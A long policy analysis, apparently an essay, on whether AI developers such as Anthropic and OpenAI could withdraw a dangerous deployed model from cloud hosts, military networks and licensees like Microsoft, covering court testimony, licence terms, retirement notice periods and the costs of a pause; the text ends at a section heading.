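Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in March that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He added that its staff could not "log into a DoW system to modify or disable the models during an operation". Anthropic could supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approved them. Ramasamy made his statements in declarations, which witnesses sign under penalty of perjury. He previously spent six years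 at AWS, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients, according to AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals*.

The court drew on a further declaration from Ramasamy in its ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to this evidence:

- Anthropic's role is limited to providing the model to the department or its main contractor. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.
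- The model doesn't change or degrade on its own. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.
- Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.
- Anthropic can't see what the department's users ask. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitoring system can't intervene.

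Anthropic had an interest in this testimony, because a working switch would have confirmed the department's fears. The department had an equally strong interest in disproving it and knew its own systems, but it offered no evidence to the contrary. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was not the department's "true concern". The court concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access".

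Anthropic made the same claim in a filing to a federal appeals court in Washington, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. The court upheld a related designation on 25 September by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority worried about Anthropic's ability to enforce restrictions "through model training". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

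As the appeals court's concern suggests, a developer does have control before delivery, when it can train the model to refuse certain tasks. This would help only if the developer knew about the danger in advance. In the pathogen example, the testers discover the capability months after delivery. Anthropic could warn the department, offer a safer replacement and refuse to supply further models, but the old one would continue to work without Anthropic's help. Anthropic also could not tell whether anyone had already used it to make a pathogen.

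The department can remove the model when it wants to. In March 2026, its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Some civilian agencies moved much faster after the president ordered them to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury finished within about a week. These customers had orders to drop the supplier, but a military user who relied on Claude and doubted Anthropic's warning might take much longer. Removing a product from a network also doesn't necessarily delete the weights a contractor has stored.

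Ramasamy's testimony concerns national security systems and shouldn't be applied unchanged to ordinary Bedrock. Anthropic can't log in to either, but on Bedrock it can ask a commercial partner that runs the service every day and can block requests for all its customers. On an isolated network, it may have to persuade a government that sees a supplier's ability to turn off its software as a threat. A remote switch for withdrawing a dangerous model would give the supplier the same power the department feared. A developer that sells to such customers should therefore exclude copies on isolated networks from any promise of complete withdrawal, or explain how the customer has agreed to stop them.

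### Who controls each arrangement

The table covers ordinary operation. "Unclear" marks a point that the public descriptions of the service leave open.

| Arrangement | Holder of the weights | Operator | Holder of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS; number and location of copies undocumented | AWS | AWS; Anthropic has no access to the accounts |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on AWS machines for newer workspaces; AWS's access to the weights unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS could probably block sign-in |
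| Claude on Google's platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Google; number of copies unclear | Google | Google; any direct control by Anthropic unclear |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, on Azure machines | Anthropic; Microsoft's access to the weights unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft could probably stop passing requests |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft could probably stop passing requests |
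| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, in addition to OpenAI's own copies | Microsoft | Microsoft; any direct control by OpenAI unclear |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, if its general rule applies | AWS, if its general rule applies | AWS; any special terms for OpenAI unclear |
| Claude on the US military's isolated networks | The department, its contractor or their cloud provider; exact holder unclear | The department and its contractors | The department and its contractors; Anthropic swore that it has none |

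## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

OpenAI would probably have to ask Microsoft to switch off the copies of its models on Azure, and Microsoft might have a legal right to refuse. Microsoft has an IP licence, a contractual right to use OpenAI's models, code or methods, through 2032. Nothing the companies have published lets OpenAI cancel the licence because a single model proves dangerous, for example because it could guide someone through making a pathogen. But they have published only two summaries, which differ on points that matter for a withdrawal.

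### The terms announced in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm, and amended it in April 2026. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) each posted the October terms, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft posted identical summaries of the amendment. Several terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies define roughly as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Inference code is the software that runs a trained model to produce answers.

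| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032 | Kept |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft's rights are exclusive until AGI | Changed: the licence is non-exclusive, and OpenAI can serve its products on any cloud |
| Weights and inference code | Microsoft retains its rights to both, and to model architecture and fine-tuning code | Omitted |
| Research IP | Microsoft's rights end when an expert panel verifies AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first | Omitted |
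| Models built after AGI | The licence includes them, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Omitted, along with the guardrails |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | Limits on computing power apply until AGI | Omitted |

The change to a non-exclusive licence does not make it easier for OpenAI to take a model back from Microsoft. OpenAI can now supply Amazon and Google too, but Microsoft can still do everything with the models that it could do before. If anything, withdrawal becomes harder, because more companies may hold copies.

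The October terms on weights and inference code matter most to whether Microsoft could carry on alone, because with both it can run a model on its own machines without OpenAI's help. With the fine-tuning code, it can also change how the model behaves. The October summary separates these from "research IP", which it defines as OpenAI's confidential methods for developing its models. Microsoft's rights to the methods expire earlier than its rights to the models. But research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research.

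"Appropriate safety guardrails" is the only phrase in either summary that might restrict Microsoft on safety grounds. It ends a sentence that extends Microsoft's rights through 2032 and adds models built after AGI. The most natural reading is that the guardrails apply to the post-AGI models, but a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that they apply to the whole extension. The summary doesn't define a guardrail or specify who decides whether one is appropriate. A guardrail could be a filter on dangerous requests, which would leave the model running, or a right to suspend the model altogether.

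The April summary doesn't mention the guardrails, so it is hard to tell whether they still apply. An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it doesn't change, so the guardrails probably survive, as do Microsoft's rights to weights and inference code. Microsoft could hardly run OpenAI's models on Azure without those rights. But the summary leaves out at least one change. It doesn't mention research IP, yet OpenAI said that it had "established a wind-down process to no longer transfer frontier research IP" beyond what Microsoft needs to commercialise, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report.

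The companies were clearer in February 2026. After OpenAI announced new partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their IP relationship "continues unchanged" and that the AGI process was also unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). A similar sentence about the guardrails in April would have removed the doubt.

The Irish Times also writes that Microsoft will retain a non-exclusive licence "after 2032", but the companies themselves write that the licence is already non-exclusive and runs *through* 2032. The difference matters for a withdrawal in the 2030s, and the companies' wording is the better guide.

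### What the public can see of the contract

The full October 2025 agreement and the April 2026 amendment appear to be unpublished. Their 36-page predecessor from 2019 is public because it became an exhibit at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). It is a poor guide to the current licence because the companies have made at least four further deals since 2019.

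Other court records show how much influence Microsoft gained with its first investment. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, describes an OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its partners, and a merger or dissolution. Microsoft's 85 per cent share of the relevant investment amounted to a veto. GeekWire's examples do not include withdrawing a model. GeekWire also cautions that the documents are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims.

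The trial didn't settle what the licence means. The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reports that jurors found Musk had waited too long to sue. A stock market listing could reveal more, because US rules generally require a company that goes public to file its most important contracts, although it may black out sensitive passages. OpenAI has already given private investors a prospectus-like document, which describes Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and a change in the partnership as a business risk, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO, CNBC reports*. That dependence gives OpenAI a reason to avoid a fight with Microsoft over withdrawing a model, even if it has a good legal case.

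### The clause that could have cut Microsoft off

For several years, OpenAI had a way to end Microsoft's access to new models. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to GeekWire, the terms that followed would have cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI.

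*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses the companies' statements and press reports to trace how the AGI clause weakened in stages. A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft secured rights to post-AGI models. The April 2026 amendment made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison infers from this that the clause is dead. The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped it.

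The old clause would have been poorly suited to withdrawing a dangerous model. It covered future models, so a model that Microsoft already had would have stayed on Azure. It also would not have applied to the pathogen example, since a model can be very good at biology without outperforming people at most kinds of work. The clause was useful to OpenAI as a threat. If Microsoft had refused to withdraw a model, OpenAI could have hinted that its board might soon invoke the clause. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". That certainty means OpenAI has lost a way to end Microsoft's access.

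### What Nadella has claimed

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has repeatedly described the company's rights as very broad. In November 2023, within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman, he told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft's customers needn't worry if OpenAI disappeared. He claimed that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work by itself, as well as the people, computing power and data. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel, he claimed that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's work on custom chips and agreed that consumer hardware was the only IP it lacked.

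Nadella had good reasons to make these claims. In 2023 he needed to calm customers whose products depended on a supplier that seemed about to collapse. In 2025 investors wanted to know what Microsoft had got for its money. He wasn't interpreting particular clauses of the contract either time.

Nadella's actions in 2023 also suggest that he didn't think the rights were enough. Microsoft set up a new subsidiary over a weekend so that it could hire OpenAI's staff, and Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that the cost was roughly $25 billion. According to GeekWire, he testified that he most wanted to avoid losing those people to a competitor. Microsoft evidently needed OpenAI's researchers to build the next model, but it would not need them to keep an existing model running on Azure. The ability to keep an existing model running is what matters for a withdrawal, and it is the most plausible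 part of Nadella's claim.

The October 2025 terms partly support his later claim. They exclude consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights and let Microsoft keep its rights to IP related to data centre hardware. But they set an end date for research IP, so "all of it" was true only for a limited period. OpenAI has since narrowed Microsoft's access further by winding down research transfers.

By 2026, Microsoft's side was claiming less. The person familiar with its position spoke of "royalty-free access to a frontier model", which leaves open whether Microsoft gets every model that OpenAI trains. Nadella testified at the Musk trial in May and defended the partnership by pointing to products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. OpenAI, by contrast, wants other clouds and future shareholders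 to see it as independent, so its description of what it will "no longer transfer" needs the same caution.

### A model on sale in Azure

If OpenAI asked Microsoft to withdraw a model that Azure customers were using and Microsoft refused, Microsoft would have the better case on the published terms. The licence plainly covers such a model through 2032, and neither summary makes the licence depend on OpenAI continuing to sell the model elsewhere. Microsoft could also argue that it gave up something valuable in April in exchange for predictable access, which it would not have if OpenAI could recall any model it had second thoughts about.

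OpenAI would probably rely on the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails". It could argue that if no available safeguard can stop the model from helping people make pathogens, Microsoft can't meet that condition and has no right to offer the model. To win, OpenAI would have to show that the phrase applies to ordinary models as well as post-AGI ones, and that it is still in force. OpenAI might have a stronger case under terms that the public hasn't seen, since commercial licences often require the user to obey the law or allow the owner to suspend a product that endangers people. OpenAI could also point to its safety agreements with state attorneys general, but a promise to a regulator doesn't by itself reduce Microsoft's rights.

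A recall clause would settle the matter by letting OpenAI suspend Microsoft's rights to a named model after a defined finding, such as a failed test for biological weapons capability, and by setting a deadline for Microsoft to end service. It would also need to specify whether Microsoft must comply before disputing the finding. If Microsoft can dispute it first, the model may stay in service for weeks.

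The licence allows Microsoft to keep selling a model but, as far as the published terms show, doesn't require it to. If OpenAI presented clear evidence that a model could help kill large numbers of people, Microsoft would have strong legal and reputational reasons to stop selling it. Microsoft is more likely to refuse if the evidence is ambiguous. For example, OpenAI's testers might think the model gives a novice significant help, while Microsoft's think the same information is in textbooks. Microsoft would then have a contractual right to rely on its own testers' opinion and keep selling the model. It would also have a financial reason to do so, because it no longer shares its revenue from these sales with OpenAI.

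### A finished model that OpenAI shelves

The licence might also give Microsoft a claim to a model that OpenAI has decided not to release, as it reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. That depends on whether a finished but unreleased model counts as an ordinary model or as research IP.

Microsoft would argue that this is an ordinary model because OpenAI trained it to sell and planned a launch date, so it was never "intended for internal deployment or research only", in the words of the October summary. Its weights would then fall outside research IP, and Microsoft would have rights to them through 2032. OpenAI couldn't shorten those rights, on Microsoft's reading, by changing its mind a few weeks before the launch.

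OpenAI would reply that its present intention decides the matter, and argue that once it has shelved a model, any remaining use is internal, which makes the model research IP. This argument would have achieved little under the October terms alone, because Microsoft also had rights to research IP, though these ended sooner, in 2030 at the latest. OpenAI's wind-down makes the argument much stronger. If OpenAI now transfers only the research IP that Microsoft needs to commercialise, and a shelved model isn't for sale, then OpenAI has nothing to hand over.

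Even then, Microsoft could object, because OpenAI's statement refers to what is necessary "for Microsoft to commercialise", and Microsoft might want to sell the model itself. It is also unclear when the wind-down ends. A "process" could take months, during which Microsoft might still receive some research IP.

Deciding between these positions requires the contract's definition of a licensed model. Microsoft has a good claim to the shelved model if the licence covers a model as soon as OpenAI finishes training it, but a weak claim or none if the licence covers a model only once OpenAI releases it. The contract might instead cover a model only once it is delivered, in which case Microsoft's claim would depend on whether OpenAI had already sent it a copy.

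OpenAI is also in a far better position to withhold a model before it reaches Azure. As long as the weights are only on systems that OpenAI controls, it can refuse to send them, and Microsoft has to negotiate or sue. But the April terms provide that OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. If OpenAI shelves a model shortly before launch, the model may therefore already be on Microsoft's machines, and OpenAI would have to get it deleted as well as cancel the launch.

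### A model that Microsoft has derived from OpenAI's

Microsoft already offers two fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models, Raptor mini and Goldeneye, commercially in GitHub Copilot. If OpenAI withdrew the original models for safety reasons, it would presumably want these withdrawn too, because fine-tuning can leave a dangerous capability in place and can weaken the original model's refusals.

The October terms anticipate that Microsoft will build on OpenAI's work. Microsoft retains rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code, which it needs to make a derived model. The terms also cover Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP to try to develop AGI. Until someone declares AGI, limits on computing power apply to the resulting models. These limits are "significantly larger" than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025, so they wouldn't restrict an ordinary fine-tuned model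 for programmers. They also have no bearing on whether OpenAI can have a finished model withdrawn, because they govern how much computing power Microsoft may use.

Microsoft could argue that a derived model is its own product because it chose the training data, paid for the training and sells the result under its own name, so a notice about the original doesn't apply. OpenAI could respond that a fine-tuned model still consists largely of OpenAI's weights, which Microsoft can run only because it has a licence, so anything that ends Microsoft's right to use the original should also end its right to use the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's argument seems better for fine-tuned models, provided that it has a right to withdraw the original, since it can hardly have a greater right over a derived model.

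The argument is weaker for a distilled model, since it contains none of OpenAI's weights. OpenAI would need a contractual term that restricts what Microsoft may do with the original model's outputs. The contract could settle both cases by defining derived models, stating whether a recall applies to them, and requiring Microsoft to keep a list of them. Without the list, OpenAI might not know which products to ask about.

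The same definition would determine what happens when the licence expires. If a fine-tuned model counts as OpenAI's IP, Microsoft would need a new licence to keep using it in 2033, but if the model belongs to Microsoft, the company could keep using it after the partnership ends.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint body for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Altman had proposed a second approval for dangerous releases before Microsoft was involved. In October 2015, while planning OpenAI with Musk, he suggested a safety board that would act as the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later, he suggested that the organisation's board should have to consent before the release of any technology that might endanger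 humanity.

Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". The board would then examine their capabilities, among other things. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

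Microsoft did not mention that it had already tested GPT-4 on the public. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without telling users. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

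Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, similarly testified at the Musk trial. She said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, as *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports. She thought the companies needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk.

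Reports of the trial differ on who was at fault. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Campbell criticised OpenAI for not upholding its safety processes, and refers to test versions of ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. The New Yorker puts more of the blame on Microsoft. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objected before the test but did little once it had begun. *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* lists the episode among the possible reasons for Altman's dismissal in 2023, because he reportedly did not share what he knew about it. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

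When The New York Times asked about the test in June 2024, Microsoft denied that it had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had shown some users in India results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Because Microsoft had a strong incentive to maintain its denial, this admission is better evidence that the review didn't happen than the testimony of a former OpenAI employee whom Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear.

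The Indian test resembles the case of the shelved model. Microsoft had a copy of a model that OpenAI had not released, and the two companies had agreed on a procedure to decide when the public could use it. The procedure failed because Microsoft was able to start the test without waiting for approval. If The New Yorker is right that OpenAI advised against the test, OpenAI's disagreement did not prevent it either.

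The episode is evidence that a joint approval procedure needs some technical control behind it, such as withholding the weights until the board has approved the model. It does not show that Microsoft would ignore a request to withdraw a dangerous model. The test was small, the model was much weaker than those of 2026, and the review process was only about a year old. Skipping a review of a model that seems harmless is also very different from continuing to sell one after its developer has found that it can help make a pathogen.

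In 2023, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board as reviewing models before release, so the board may not have the authority to recall a model that customers already use. Neither the October 2025 announcement nor the April 2026 one mentions the board, and it is unclear whether it still meets.

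## Notice periods, purchase commitments and the cost of a pause

Even when a developer and a cloud agree that a model is dangerous, the cloud has already told its customers how long they can rely on it. Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud all publish retirement rules that set how long a model stays on sale and how much notice customers get. The rules suit ordinary retirements, in which a newer model replaces an older one. The notice often runs to months, but in the pathogen example the developer would want the model withdrawn the same day.

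The cloud providers have kept ways to act faster than the notice periods, so those periods alone are unlikely to keep a dangerous model in service. The cost of a sudden stop is probably the bigger obstacle, and it is very different for the developer, the host and the customers.

### How much warning customers get

Microsoft says a generally available model on Azure (one it considers ready for commercial use) normally stays in service for 18 months. For the last six of those months, only customers who have already deployed the model can use it. Microsoft notifies them at least 60 days before the retirement date and doesn't grant extensions. After that date, every request fails. Some models are retired sooner. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5.5 for retirement a year after its April release. It also listed every Claude model as a preview, a status that entitles customers to only 30 days'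 notice.

Amazon Bedrock's retirement rules depend on when a model launched. Models launched before 7 September 2026 stay available for at least 12 months, and customers get at least six months' notice before retirement, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets no standard minimum for newer models. Each has its own earliest retirement date and a notice period of either six months or 45 days. For example, GPT-6 Astra launched on Bedrock on 8 September 2026 and will stay available until at least 8 September 2027, with six months' notice before retirement, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

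AWS's customer agreement has a general exception for emergencies, unlike either set of Bedrock rules. AWS (2026) promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a service. It may give less notice to deal with an emergency, avoid harm to itself or its services, respond to claims or lost licences over someone else's intellectual property, or comply with the law.

Google Cloud (2026) also promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a materially similar replacement. Yet Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists dates that gave customers about six months' notice for most Claude models, and about one month for Claude 3 Opus in 2025. Google may count a newer Claude model as a materially similar replacement, or it may not count a single model as a service.

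| Where customers buy the model | Guaranteed availability | Normal notice | Grounds for moving faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, generally available models | 18 months, less for some models | At least 60 days | "Compliance or security issues" |
| Azure, previews | Typically 90 days | At least 30 days | "Compliance or security issues" |
| Bedrock, launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months | At least 6 months | An emergency, harm to AWS or its services, intellectual property claims or a lost licence, the law |
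| Bedrock, launched since then | Set for each model | 6 months or 45 days | As for older models; for GPT-6.1 Sol, also OpenAI's exceptions for safety or compliance |
| Google's platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Set for some models | 12 months in the general terms; about 6 for most Claude models | The law, a material security risk, a substantial burden |

Actual notice can be shorter than the stated periods. Under the older Bedrock rules, a model should spend at least six months in "Legacy" status before it retires. But for Claude 3 Haiku in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, AWS lists only 34 days between entering Legacy status and retirement on 13 November 2026. Customers there may have expected the retirement, because the same model had entered Legacy status in other regions in March.

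None of the clouds' general exceptions mentions danger to the public. They seem designed for problems with the service itself, such as a security hole. Microsoft could reasonably treat a model that helps people make pathogens as a compliance issue, and AWS could treat it as an emergency. Google's exception for a material security risk fits this case less naturally, but its exception for a substantial economic burden is very broad. A customer could contest a sudden stop, but their argument would probably be weak.

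OpenAI's rule for its own API is clearer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless "safety or compliance concerns" require something faster. AWS has adopted this rule, including the exception, for one OpenAI model on Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol. AWS's entry for Astra has a one-year minimum and doesn't mention a safety exception, even though Astra is the model whose cyberattack abilities OpenAI rates as Critical. AWS could still rely on the emergency exception in its customer agreement, but giving every frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol's terms would be simpler.

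These exceptions all concern the cloud's duty to its customers. They let the cloud stop quickly but don't require it to, and they give the developer no right to insist. But AWS can skip the notice when it loses a licence, so a developer whose contract let it cancel AWS's licence might be able to remove AWS's legal reason to wait. OpenAI may not be able to do the same with Microsoft, whose licence runs through 2032.

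### GPT-4o's many retirement dates

OpenAI removed its 2024 model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Microsoft and OpenAI published separate schedules for other channels.

| Date | Channel | What ended or was due to end |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT | GPT-4o in the app |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI's API | The version called chatgpt-4o-latest |
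| 31 March 2026 | Azure, Standard deployments | Two versions from May and August 2024, which Microsoft replaced with GPT-5.1 |
| 1 October 2026 | Azure | All remaining GPT-4o deployments except customers' fine-tuned versions |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI's API | The version from May 2024 |
| 1 October 2027 | Azure | Customers' fine-tuned versions |

Some Azure customers could therefore use GPT-4o for more than seven months after it left ChatGPT. Customers with fine-tuned versions have a further year. This complicates a withdrawal, because a host following its normal schedule would keep serving fine-tuned versions long after removing the original.

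OpenAI was replacing an ageing model and had no safety reason to insist on a single date. But such gaps between platforms' retirement dates are typical. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, about two months before it is due to leave Azure. Azure is due to retire o3, an older reasoning model, eight weeks before OpenAI does. Google scheduled Claude 3.7 Sonnet to end on 11 May 2026, while AWS planned to serve it in London and Mumbai until 13 November. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 on its separate cloud for US government customers until October 2027, a year longer than on commercial Azure.

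Resellers add their own retirement dates. *Scheduled for Retirement*, by the German IT company T-Systems, listed 30 November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.

Access can also continue after a public retirement date. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown. On Bedrock, requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer. A promise of complete withdrawal needs to rule out these arrangements explicitly.

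### Refunds and claims after a sudden stop

If a host withdraws a model halfway through a period for which customers have reserved capacity, the customers may have paid for something they can no longer use. They may also have a claim under a service level agreement, in which the host promises that a service will be available for a stated share of the time and gives customers credit towards their bills if it falls short.

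On Azure, the customer may have little to claim back, because reserved capacity isn't tied to one model. Microsoft lets customers move it to another model in the same family of deployments, and can transfer the traffic within 20 to 30 minutes without interruption. Checking that the customer's software works with the new model could still take weeks, but Microsoft could argue that it was still supplying the capacity the customer had bought.

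When a model retires, Microsoft automatically moves customers without reserved capacity to a replacement, unless they have chosen otherwise. This could help in an emergency, since customers who lost access to a dangerous model might get a safer one instead of an error. AWS doesn't migrate customers automatically, so software that used the model would fail until customers changed it.

AWS sells reserved capacity on Bedrock for a particular model, so a customer who lost that model would have a stronger case for a refund. However, AWS doesn't offer reserved capacity for Astra, and didn't for Fable 5 at launch. Customers pay for what they use, so they would stop paying after a withdrawal. For the most capable models on Bedrock, refunds for reserved capacity may therefore be a small problem.

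AWS's standard agreement also protects AWS from most larger claims. Suppose a company pays AWS $10,000 a month for a model and earns $200,000 a month from a product that depends on it. AWS withdraws the model without warning, and the product is down for a month. The company can't recover its lost revenue, because the agreement makes neither side liable for lost revenue or, apart from service credits, for the unavailability of a service. For claims the agreement does allow, the limit would normally be what the company had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, in this case $120,000.

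The company might not receive credits either, because AWS could argue that discontinuing a model is different from a service breaking down. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, and some laws override such limits. But under the standard terms the customer bears most of the cost of a sudden stop, so fear of customer lawsuits is not a very convincing reason for AWS to refuse one. Lost sales and angry customers are more likely to deter it.

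The contract between the developer and the cloud may divide these costs differently. If AWS had to refund its customers because Anthropic recalled a model, AWS might want Anthropic to cover the refunds. A developer that had agreed to this would have to weigh refunds to every partner cloud's customers, as well as to its own, before recalling a model.

### OpenAI's attempt to cut off Cursor

OpenAI recently set a date to end access for Cursor, a programming tool, and then let the date pass. In August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX, Cursor's owner, that it intended to stop supplying models to the tool, and proposed a cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI said this was because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, Reuters reports. SpaceX also develops the rival Grok models, and its owner, Elon Musk, had sued OpenAI.

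OpenAI temporarily extended access beyond 12 November. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement under which Cursor, by then called Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the more capable Astra models. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and OpenAI said it had improved its own safeguards. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms.

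Cursor isn't reported to have held any of OpenAI's weights, so OpenAI could presumably have ended Cursor's access by refusing its requests, without asking anyone to delete a copy. Yet OpenAI gave more than ten weeks' notice, extended the deadline and then reversed the decision. It was concerned about how one customer might use the models and had not found that a model was dangerous to the public, so it had good reason to give Cursor's users time and to negotiate.

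The outcome may even have been good for safety, if the new protections work. The threat of losing access seems to have given OpenAI some bargaining power. A developer would have much less power over a host that already had the weights and a long licence. In the pathogen example, negotiation would be a poor response because the model would stay available while the companies talked.

### What a pause costs the developer

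In May 2026, Anthropic stated that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, it would have lost about $2.4 billion if it had earned nothing during the 19-day Fable 5 suspension. This is an upper limit on the revenue lost in those days, because withdrawing one model leaves the others on sale.

The actual loss depends on how much of the revenue comes from the withdrawn model and how many customers switch to another. If, for illustration, the model brings in 30 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and half of this spending moves to other Claude models, Anthropic loses 15 per cent of its revenue, or about $370 million over 19 days. It also saves the cost of running the model for the customers who stop. If that cost is 40 per cent of the price, the lost margin is about $220 million.

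Anthropic would lose less revenue than the calculation suggests if its figure includes the full price that customers pay through Amazon and Google, and the clouds keep a share. A stock market prospectus could help if it reported how much revenue comes through each cloud, what share the clouds keep and who pays for refunds after a recall.

Other bills would continue during a pause. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. A developer with a commitment like this can use the computing power for other models or research, but if the contract requires payment regardless of the developer's sales, it would owe the same amount during a pause while earning less.

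Losing customers permanently could cost a developer more than the pause itself. If customers who supply 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue left for good, Anthropic would lose about $940 million in the first year, more than twice the $370 million of lost revenue in the example. A business that has had to rebuild its software at short notice may decide not to depend on that developer again. The risk is greater for a developer that acts alone, since its rivals would still be selling similar models.

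OpenAI has reversed model removals under much milder pressure. When it introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, which disrupted customers' work, and it restored some of them after complaints, according to VentureBeat. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, a petition to keep it reportedly gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and National Herald reports that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions or wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft.

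These users were attached to a model that OpenAI wanted to replace. OpenAI would have a much better reason to ignore complaints if the model could help someone make a pathogen. But OpenAI might not be able to publish the evidence, and customers who couldn't see it might suspect that the company was exaggerating the danger or wanted to sell them something more expensive.

The developer has to weigh these costs against the harm that a pause might prevent. Suppose that leaving the model in service could lead to an attack that causes $1 trillion of damage. Even a pause that cost the full $2.4 billion would be worthwhile for society if it had more than about a one in 400 chance of preventing the attack. If the pause cost $370 million, the threshold would be about one in 2,700. These estimates leave out what the model's users would lose, and also the deaths from an attack, which are hard to express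 in dollars.

A developer that cared only about its own finances would keep a model running in some cases where society would be better off without it. Pausing the model is certain to lose the developer revenue, whereas most of the damage from an attack using the model would fall on other people. Courts might order the developer to pay compensation, but it can't pay more than it has, and the victims might struggle to prove that the attack depended on the model. There are fewer such cases if an attack would also lead governments to shut the developer down, or if its managers care about the victims for their own sake.

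### What a pause costs the host

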